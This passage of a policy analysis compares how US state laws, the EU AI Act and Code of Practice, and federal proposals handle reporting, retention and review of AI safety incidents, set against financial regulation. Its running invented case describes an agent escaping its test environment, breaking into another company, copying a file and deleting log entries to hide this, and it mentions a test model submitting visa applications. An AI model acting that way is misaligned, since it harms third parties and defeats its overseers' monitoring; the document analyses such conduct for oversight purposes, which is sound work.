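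Participants at the workshop said that the prompts, outputs and records of tool use investigators want may contain sensitive information, a problem that any retention rule for AI will face. A broker's order ticket holds a few facts about one trade, whereas a chat with an AI model may include a user's medical history or a company's source code. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident occurs.

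Privacy is a weaker reason to delete logs from internal tests, because the agent usually works on invented tasks and the developer's own staff write the prompts. But if an agent breaks into another company's systems, its logs may contain that company's data. The developer then needs the logs to investigate, and the victim has good reason to want strict limits on who can read them.

| Source | Record | Minimum period | Binding or voluntary |
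|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Binding, but not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Six months | Binding, but not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation | Ten years for the copy held by a foreign provider's EU representative | Binding |
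| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Documentation of serious incidents | None set | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation of serious incidents | Five years | Voluntary to sign |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted information from published safety documents | Five years | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | Evidence behind incident reports | None | No duty to keep it |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Evidence behind incident reports | None known | No known duty to keep it |
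| China's deep synthesis rules | Records of illegal or harmful AI-generated content | None known | Binding |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Weights, checkpoints, environments, logs and rejected tool calls | None known | Voluntary |
| GovAI's proposal | Data that the law would specify | None known | Proposal for binding rules |
| SAFE draft | Nine categories of evidence | None known | Proposal for a voluntary scheme |

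## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

American state laws on frontier AI do not always require a developer to tell the state when its agent leaves its test environment, breaks into another company and copies that company's files. EU law covers a wider range of events. The White House has demanded immediate reports of every incident, but no federal law requires them.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

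California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

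In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

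Three of the four kinds therefore require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in America, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. It also would not have to report a model that copied itself to an outside server and did no damage there. Only deception of the developer can lead to a report before anyone is harmed, so how much warning the states get depends on how that category is worded.

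### When a model deceives its developer

In the invented case from the first section, an agent reached the internet through a misconfigured server and copied another company's file. It hid nothing from its developer, so the developer would not have to report the incident. If the agent had also deleted the lines in the network log that showed the connection, the developer would have to check whether the incident met each element of the definition.

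The agent must have used "deceptive techniques", which SB 53 doesn't define. Deleting log entries to hide a connection seems a clear example. A misleading summary of the agent's own work is harder to classify, because the developer would have to tell deception from an ordinary mistake.

The deception must be aimed at the developer. A model that deceives a user, a police force or another company does not meet this element, however much harm it causes.

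The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model's false claim to have finished a task is not enough on its own. Deleting the log entries qualifies because the developer relied on the log to see where the agent went.

Developers don't have to report this behaviour when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. They tempt models to deceive them in such tests, and if they had to report every deception, they would have a reason to test less. The programming exercise in the invented case was not such a test. An evaluation of hacking skills probably isn't one either, because it invites the model to attack a target, not to mislead the people running the evaluation.

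Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law sets no baseline for measuring the increase, and the developer makes the first judgement. It could argue that hiding the theft of one file is no evidence about the chance of 50 deaths. A critic could reply that the developer's low estimate of that chance assumed its monitoring worked. The critic has the better argument if the model can already carry out serious cyberattacks, because monitoring is then one of the main limits on the risk. The developer's position is more reasonable if the model is weaker.

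The states therefore require developers to report a far smaller class of events than the control incidents that federal agencies want them to handle and report voluntarily. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movements of machinery as examples of control incidents. A developer would have to report either to the states only if it caused grave harm or involved deceiving the developer. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

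A high threshold spares regulators from reading many trivial reports. But there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a state could drop the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, and a small staff could still read every report.

### Fifteen days in California, 72 hours in New York

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

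SB 53 doesn't explain what it means to discover a critical safety incident. An engineer may find the deleted log entries on Monday, but the company may need until Friday to conclude that they show an increased catastrophic risk. The 15 days could start on either day. American exchanges raised the same problem with the SEC's initial proposal to start their deadline when a manager "becomes aware" of an event.

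New York has a better rule for when the deadline starts. From 1 January 2027, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the official text of this part of the law, doesn't specify that the earlier starting point governs, so a developer might argue that it can wait for its own determination. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the words about reasonable belief with almost no purpose.

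New York also requires notice within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, on the same terms as California. Ordinary reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already requires the firms it licenses to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, so it has experience with this kind of notice.

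Illinois's SB 315 applies to the same class of incident and also requires outside audits.

### What a state report must contain

The reports themselves can be very short. California and New York both require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. For the altered version of the invented case, this report might be enough:

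> On 2 March, during internal testing, an agent left its test environment and deleted the log entries that showed this. We consider this a critical safety incident because the model deceived our monitoring and has advanced hacking skills.

The report doesn't name the model or the company whose file the agent copied, and neither law expressly requires it to. It also omits the date the developer concluded that an incident had occurred, a date that exchanges must give the SEC. A state official who knew only that the incident took place on 2 March could not tell whether the developer had reported it on time. The state offices may be able to ask for more on their forms, but the statutes don't require them to.

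A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report. Unlike Regulation SCI, neither state law requires updates, an interim report or a final report. A developer could therefore meet its reporting duty in the first few days, when it knows least. The state reporting rules also do not require the developer to tell the company that its agent broke into.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California and New York. Both states must review every report from a developer but may choose which public reports to review. Victims can therefore alert the state, but a company that finds a strange login on its server may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

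### Penalties and secrecy in the states

California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer that fails to report. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for them. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

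These sums are small next to the $10 million that Intercontinental Exchange paid for giving notice a few days late. Fear of the publicity if someone later exposes its silence is more likely than these penalties to make a developer report. That fear is weaker when nobody outside the company knows about the incident, which is when the state most needs the report.

Both states specifically exempt incident reports from public-records requests. This protects developers more firmly than the general exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act protect exchanges.

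The exemptions restrict public access to the reports but still allow officials to share them. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may also share reports, and the exemption still applies to copies held by other government bodies. The office must consider sending reports, where appropriate, to the state attorney general, who brings cases against developers. Neither state can set a federal agency's disclosure rules, so the Freedom of Information Act would apply to any copy sent to a federal agency.

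The public will get yearly summaries with anonymised and aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

Both laws also let developers follow a federal standard instead, if the state office has formally accepted it. The standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules, but it can be guidance rather than law. A developer that chooses this option but doesn't follow the standard violates state law. The two states could therefore make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against companies that had opted into it. The October 2026 practices seem too loose to qualify because they set no comparable deadline. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time as they submit them to Washington, while California's law has no such condition.

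### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Under the European definition, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One death is enough, whereas the American definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But one of the listed outcomes must actually occur, so a near miss doesn't qualify. In the invented case, the theft might breach people's fundamental rights if the copied file held personal data about many of them, but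 if it held only a test program, the developer could argue that nothing serious had happened.

"Without undue delay" gives a company a lot of discretion over when to report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice replaces it with fixed deadlines for developers that have signed its safety and security chapter.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
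| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of law protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The Act's own deadlines for high-risk systems also allow more time for a death than for a power cut, and they match the 2, 10 and 15 days in EU law on medical devices. This order seems reasonable because a hospital may need time to find out whether a device contributed to a patient's death, whereas a threat to many people calls for a warning before anyone is sure of the cause.

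The five-day deadline matters most for agents that break out of tests. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, but the Code includes them, along with cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside machine. Under the Code, a developer should therefore report stolen weights in the EU within five days, even if nobody is injured.

The time allowed for reporting under the Code starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. The developer does not need proof, because the Code also covers cases where it suspects a causal link with reasonable likelihood. If a company knows about a break-in but has no reason to connect it with its model, the time has not started.

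The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, compared with five business days under Regulation SCI. Sixty days seems reasonable for AI, because the report must include a root cause analysis, and finding out why a model acted as it did can take weeks of experiments. The report must also describe related patterns the developer has noticed while monitoring its model, and this description can include data on near misses. The developer can keep records of a near miss in its own files if no serious incident follows.

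A developer that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline for reporting. GovAI points out that the European system also doesn't require an independent outside investigation after a report.

### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law.

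The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notice. The SEC under Regulation SCI and the two state offices in California and New York have no equivalent deadline to act.

Some providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. For certain high-risk systems, Article 73 requires these providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so they do not have to report the same failure twice. This may benefit banks and insurers that report computer failures under DORA.

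### When the EU duties apply

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the Act.

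Article 73 will have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

It is less clear whether Article 55 applies to a model that a developer is still testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the duties for models with systemic risk cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. It is therefore uncertain whether a developer must report an agent that escapes from a laboratory test and attacks a real company. The exclusion is meant to avoid interfering with research, which is a weak reason to ignore an accident that has reached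 someone else's computers, but a developer could still dispute the duty to report in court.

### Confidentiality in the EU

Article 55 applies the Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, to the information that developers submit. The Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against intruders and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

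Article 78 differs from the American state exemptions, which remove incident reports from public-records law. The EU's law on access to documents lets EU institutions refuse a request to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A journalist's request for a report would probably be refused, but an official would have to weigh it first. As in the United States, confidentiality doesn't prevent the authorities from using a report in proceedings against the developer that sent it.

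### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic told the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, about several past incidents. In one, a test model had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website. The task force responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and said this process was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement.

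The demand lacks most of what a workable reporting rule needs. The statement doesn't define an incident, name an office that receives reports or specify when "immediately" begins. Read literally, "incidents involving their models" could include a chatbot giving one user bad medical advice. Curi and colleagues note that the statement also leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public. This combines confidential notice, warnings to victims and public disclosure. Financial law separates the three because each requires different details at a different time.

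The demand isn't legally binding either. No federal statute or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and the task force is not a regulator, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The task force's statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. But according to Delo, the accord that companies signed at the White House in September only commits them to find and fix safety problems; it sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to notify a regulator.

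Companies may comply anyway. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against developers that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. That threat could frighten them more than a $1 million penalty. But a developer can't check whether it has complied with a demand that has no definition or deadline, and officials could treat two companies differently for the same delay.

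### The federal reporting process so far

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and put Michael in charge of building a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safety limits) and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

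Two days later the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the group was considering mandatory requirements. Its recommendations are due within 120 days. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began when the task force was created, which MeriTalk dates to 4 October, or 12 February if it began when the charter was adopted on 15 October, as Stan counts it.

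The administration does not appear to have adopted a process for reporting incidents by early December. On 3 December, officials and six companies that had signed the accord met and agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and setting minimum standards for internal controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no system for reporting incidents.

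For now, developers can follow the voluntary federal practices of 16 October. According to National Law Review, a developer should first make any legally required reports, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement. It should then volunteer information on control incidents and near misses to specialised AI centres at NIST and the NSA. That report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

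The practices also recommend that developers notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. If an agent passes through a university's server to reach a bank, the developer should warn the university too. The practices also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams. These recommendations go well beyond the state laws, but they are not binding.

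Hoefer observes that Michael's system and the practices differ in scope. The task force is looking at all kinds of incidents with advanced models, including attacks by people, while the practices concern agents that overstep their limits without being told to. If the two remain separate, a developer may have to decide on the first day whether a person directed the agent, so that it knows where to send the notice.

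### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the federal government a proper reporting rule. It uses the same term as the states, "critical safety incident", but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of the four categories. Any theft of a frontier model's weights or unauthorised access to them would count, as would any loss of control of a frontier model. The bill doesn't define loss of control, and developers would no doubt dispute whether an agent that left its test environment for ten minutes had escaped control or only breached a limit.

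A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The bill omits New York's alternative starting point, the developer's own determination that an incident has occurred, and so avoids ambiguity about when the 72 hours begin. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

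Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have to contain little more than the states require, but the under secretary could add requirements by regulation, such as the date of detection or the names of affected companies, without a new act of Congress.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A report submitted 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and could sue developers unless the federal attorney general has already brought a case.

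Only Commerce Department staff who need the information would have access to it. The bill exempts reports by outside verifiers from the Freedom of Information Act, but its section on incident reports contains no such exemption, so developers would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions. The omission looks like an oversight, since a description of a security hole can be as sensitive as a verifier's findings.

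The text dates from 22 July 2026. Delo reported in the autumn that two federal bills had stalled in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act and a bill on the development and deployment of advanced models. Delo's description of the second bill matches the FRONTIER Act's stated purpose.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover companies that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion.

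These companies would have to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The law firm's summary gives a reporting deadline only for outside evaluators, who would review developers regularly and have 72 hours to tell the department about an "imminent enumerated risk". An evaluator can report something the developer would prefer to keep quiet, but only if the evaluator has seen it.

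The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Developers would benefit because they could notify one federal office instead of several state offices. The public would lose if the federal definition or deadline were weaker than New York's. A federal law could avoid that loss by replacing only state rules that are no stricter than its own. Anthropic has an interest in the terms because the bill would regulate it.

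### One incident under the different deadlines

Suppose an engineer discovers at 09:00 on Monday 15 March 2027 that an agent has broken into another company and deleted the log entries that recorded the break-in. She knows at once which model was involved. By 15:00 on Wednesday, her colleagues have enough facts to reasonably believe this is a critical safety incident. Nobody is in physical danger, and her company has signed the EU Code.

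If the Code covers this test and the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send its first report to the AI Office by Saturday 20 March. New York's deadline is 15:00 that day, and the FRONTIER Act would have set the same deadline if Congress had passed it. California's report is due on 30 March or 1 April, depending on whether the company discovered the critical safety incident on Monday or Wednesday. Regulation SCI would have required an exchange in the same position to call the SEC on Wednesday afternoon and submit a written notice by 15:00 on Thursday.

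The table compares the rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out Illinois.

| Rule or proposal | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | In force since January 2026 |
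| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or has facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident, with no exact starting point | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
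| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary to sign |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider finds a causal link or a likely one; the final date runs from awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Effective from December 2027 or August 2028 |
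| White House demand | Not stated | "Immediately" | Not stated | No basis in statute |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | A control incident or near miss | None known | NIST and the NSA | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer has facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or law enforcement for the 24-hour notice | Bill, apparently stalled |
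| Anthropic's draft bill | A major safety incident | None known for developers; 72 hours for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk | Department of Commerce | Private draft |

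## Who reviews the records, and how often?

To find incidents that a company misjudged, forgot or chose to hide, someone has to read its records without waiting for a notice, because a reporting deadline won't reveal them. In finance, companies and regulators' examiners do most of these reviews, and outside auditors do some. AI developers face versions of all three kinds of review, but no rule expressly requires the reviewers to read the whole incident log.

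### Reviews by the company

An exchange must review its compliance with Regulation SCI at least once each calendar year. According to the eCFR, the review must assess the risks to the exchange's systems and whether its internal controls are well designed and effective. These controls include physical security, computer access, software development and IT management. The exchange needs to run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its systems, only once every three years.

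A requirement to conduct a review "once each calendar year" allows almost two years between reviews. An exchange could finish one in January 2026 and the next in December 2027.

The reviewers must be objective and have appropriate experience. An exchange can use its own internal auditors, but an engineer who built a system would hardly be objective about it. Suppose the reviewers finish on 20 November 2026. Their report must reach senior management, including the chief executive and the general counsel, by 20 December. If it arrives on 18 December, the board and the SEC must receive it by 16 February 2027, including any criticism the chief executive disagrees with. Any response from management must be sent with it.

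Since the review covers compliance with the whole regulation, it should cover the duties to report incidents and to record trivial ones. But the rule doesn't expressly require reviewers to read the incident records, so an exchange could review its firewalls thoroughly and barely look at those records.

Regulation SCI also requires exchanges to periodically review how they alert the responsible managers to possible incidents, and to fix any deficiencies promptly. It sets no interval for these reviews. At Intercontinental Exchange, such a review could have revealed that the email system did not alert compliance staff to intrusions rated medium.

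FINRA Rule 3120 requires brokers to designate one or more principals (registered senior staff) to test whether the firm's supervisory procedures are reasonably designed to keep it within the law, and to change them where the tests show a need. At least once a year, these principals must report to senior management on the test results, significant exceptions and any new procedures. The tests should expose gaps like the one at Benjamin Edwards, which had no procedure for checking whether staff followed its ban on business texts.

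Brokers with gross revenue of $200 million or more must add a count of the customer complaints and internal investigations they reported to FINRA in the previous year. The count shows management the trend in reported problems but leaves out any the firm failed to report.

FINRA Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance policies. The chief executive must also have met the chief compliance officer in the previous 12 months to discuss those processes. The board and the audit committee receive a report describing them. The chief executive does not certify that the firm obeyed every rule, which nobody at a large bank could honestly do. The certification makes it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance of how the firm checks itself, though it can easily become a formality if nobody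 reads the test results.

Investment advisers have a simpler duty. Since 2004 they have had to review at least once a year whether their compliance policies are adequate and work in practice. In 2023 the SEC also required them to document this review in writing, as part of a package of rules that mostly concerned advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the whole package in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*, including the documentation requirement, even though that requirement applied to all registered advisers and the court's reasoning was about private funds.

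The annual review and the duty to keep any records made of it for five years survived because they came from the older rule. An adviser that writes nothing down may therefore comply with the rule, but will struggle to convince an examiner that the review took place.

### Examinations without suspicion

The SEC can inspect a broker's or an exchange's records without suspecting a violation. The Securities Exchange Act makes them subject to "reasonable periodic, special, or other examinations" whenever the SEC considers these necessary for investors or the public interest. The SEC has a similar power over investment advisers. FINRA can also demand records from brokers and suspend or expel those that refuse.

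Examiners usually send a list of the documents they want, interview staff and finish with a private letter setting out any deficiencies. They can refer serious cases to the enforcement division. FINRA examines each broker at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. In recent years the SEC has examined roughly 10 to 15% of registered advisers annually, so an average adviser might wait seven to ten years between examinations.

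An examiner looking for unreported incidents has to start from evidence the firm created for some other purpose. Suppose an exchange's technical support desk recorded 60 faults in its trading systems during one quarter. The exchange sent the SEC two immediate notices and listed 41 trivial disruptions in its quarterly summary. The examiner matches these 43 events with the support tickets and asks about the other 17. Some will be duplicates, and some will describe faults that disrupted nothing. If one ticket describes an hour in which customers could not cancel orders, the exchange probably failed to report an incident.

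Examiners who start from the notices and check them against the tickets can tell whether the exchange described its reported incidents accurately, but not whether it failed to report others. They can use the same method for brokers, comparing a broker's complaint files with the reports it made under FINRA Rule 4530.

Several parts of Regulation SCI make this work easier. According to the SEC, the record-keeping rule helps examiners identify the causes and consequences of an event, and they can see whom to ask from the list of responsible managers. Exchanges must also report material changes to their systems, including planned ones, every quarter, so an examiner can check whether a run of faults began after a software update.

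Even rare examinations give firms a reason to keep good records, because firms don't know which quarter the examiner will choose. That incentive disappears if firms can lawfully delete the evidence before the examiner arrives.

### California's yearly and quarterly reviews

Large frontier developers in California must review their safety framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. The law doesn't define a material change. Since the framework covers the response to critical safety incidents, a sensible review would include checking whether that process worked during the year. But the duty is to review the framework, and a developer could do that without consulting its incident log.

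California also requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. Internal use includes having a model write code or run experiments inside the company. Developers must send the summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. They submit them through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

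These are summaries of risk assessments, whereas the quarterly reports under Regulation SCI list incidents. If agents broke out of their test environments ten times in one quarter, a developer could write that it considered the risk of a catastrophe low, without mentioning any of the escapes. An honest assessment would take them into account, but the law doesn't specify what evidence an assessment must use or how often a developer must make one. Within OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

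From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The text on the legal database Counsel Stack limits each report to incidents that OES has reviewed since the previous one. The first report could be almost empty, since California officials judged that even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Legislators who read only that report might conclude that there were few serious incidents in 2026.

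*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the idea behind California's law is for developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while the government checks their claims. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

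In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside AI laboratories to conduct periodic audits. He also asked whether verifiers should check developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. He did not list incident logs, but he asked for a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report.

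The resulting recommendations appeared in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces proposals for independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings. These proposals would need new legislation.

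Auditors who depend on developers for their next contract may hesitate to criticise them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes this remark and describes two proposed remedies. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers. Assignment seems the stronger remedy, because a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

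### Illinois's outside audits

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first qualifies as one after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days from qualifying to hire an auditor.

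Lawyers differ on what the audit covers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the auditor examines compliance with the act's obligations, which would include the duty to report incidents. DLA Piper (2026) writes that the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks. The narrower reading fits the wording better. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed calls for an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, and incident reporting is in a separate section.

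An auditor may still have to look at incidents, because Illinois, like California, requires developers to cover them in their frameworks and to comply with those frameworks. The auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise in its framework to record every unexpected escape from a test environment, but has little to test if the developer promised only to "respond appropriately".

The senate's version helps protect the auditor's independence by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and by forbidding the developer to make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. These limits protect trade secrets, though a ban on notes would make it hard to compare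 a long log with a year of incident reports.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. Under the senate's text, even the attorney general gets only a redacted version on request. An Illinois official may therefore know that the auditor found a deviation but not which control failed. The SEC, by contrast, gets the full SCI review.

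### The EU AI Office

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess their safety framework at least every 12 months once their model is on the market. The assessment covers whether they followed the framework and the reasons for any departures. Serious incidents and near misses can be grounds for an earlier assessment. The EU requirement is closer to a review of the log than California's yearly duty is, because it would be hard for a developer to list its departures without looking at what went wrong.

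The Code also requires independent outside evaluators for new frontier models, except models similar to ones already shown to be safe. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). These evaluators test the model, not the company's records, so they may find that the model can escape from a test environment but not learn that it has already done so.

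Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers under the AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission, of which the office is part, request the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, including records of serious incidents, and any further information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

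A developer that refuses a request risks a fine. Kodama and Chen add that companies that haven't signed the Code may receive more requests because the office knows less about how they comply.

The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask for a developer's whole incident log if it needed the log to check whether the developer had missed a report. That would resemble the SEC's power over brokers, but the AI Act doesn't require such checks at any fixed interval, so they would happen only when the office decided to ask.

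### Which reviews reach unreported incidents?

| Review | Who carries it out | How often | Must it cover unreported incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI review | Objective staff or outsiders | Each calendar year | Not expressly, though the duty to record them is within its scope |
| FINRA Rule 3120 tests | The broker | At least yearly | No |
| Adviser's annual review | The adviser | At least yearly | No |
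| SEC examination | SEC staff | No fixed interval | No, but examiners can demand the records |
| California framework review | The developer | At least yearly | No |
| California summaries of internal-use risk | The developer writes them and OES receives them | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | No |
| Illinois audit | An outside auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Only if the developer's framework covers them |
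| EU Code framework assessment | The developer | At least every 12 months | Only if they involved a departure from the framework |
| AI Office requests and evaluations | The AI Office or its experts | No fixed interval | No, but the office can request records |

Finance's written rules have the same gap, but examiners can fill it in practice because they may ask for any record a firm must keep and don't have to explain first what they suspect. The incident-reporting provisions in California and Illinois require officials to review what developers send them, but don't give them a comparable right to inspect the records developers keep.

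### Who would read the files?

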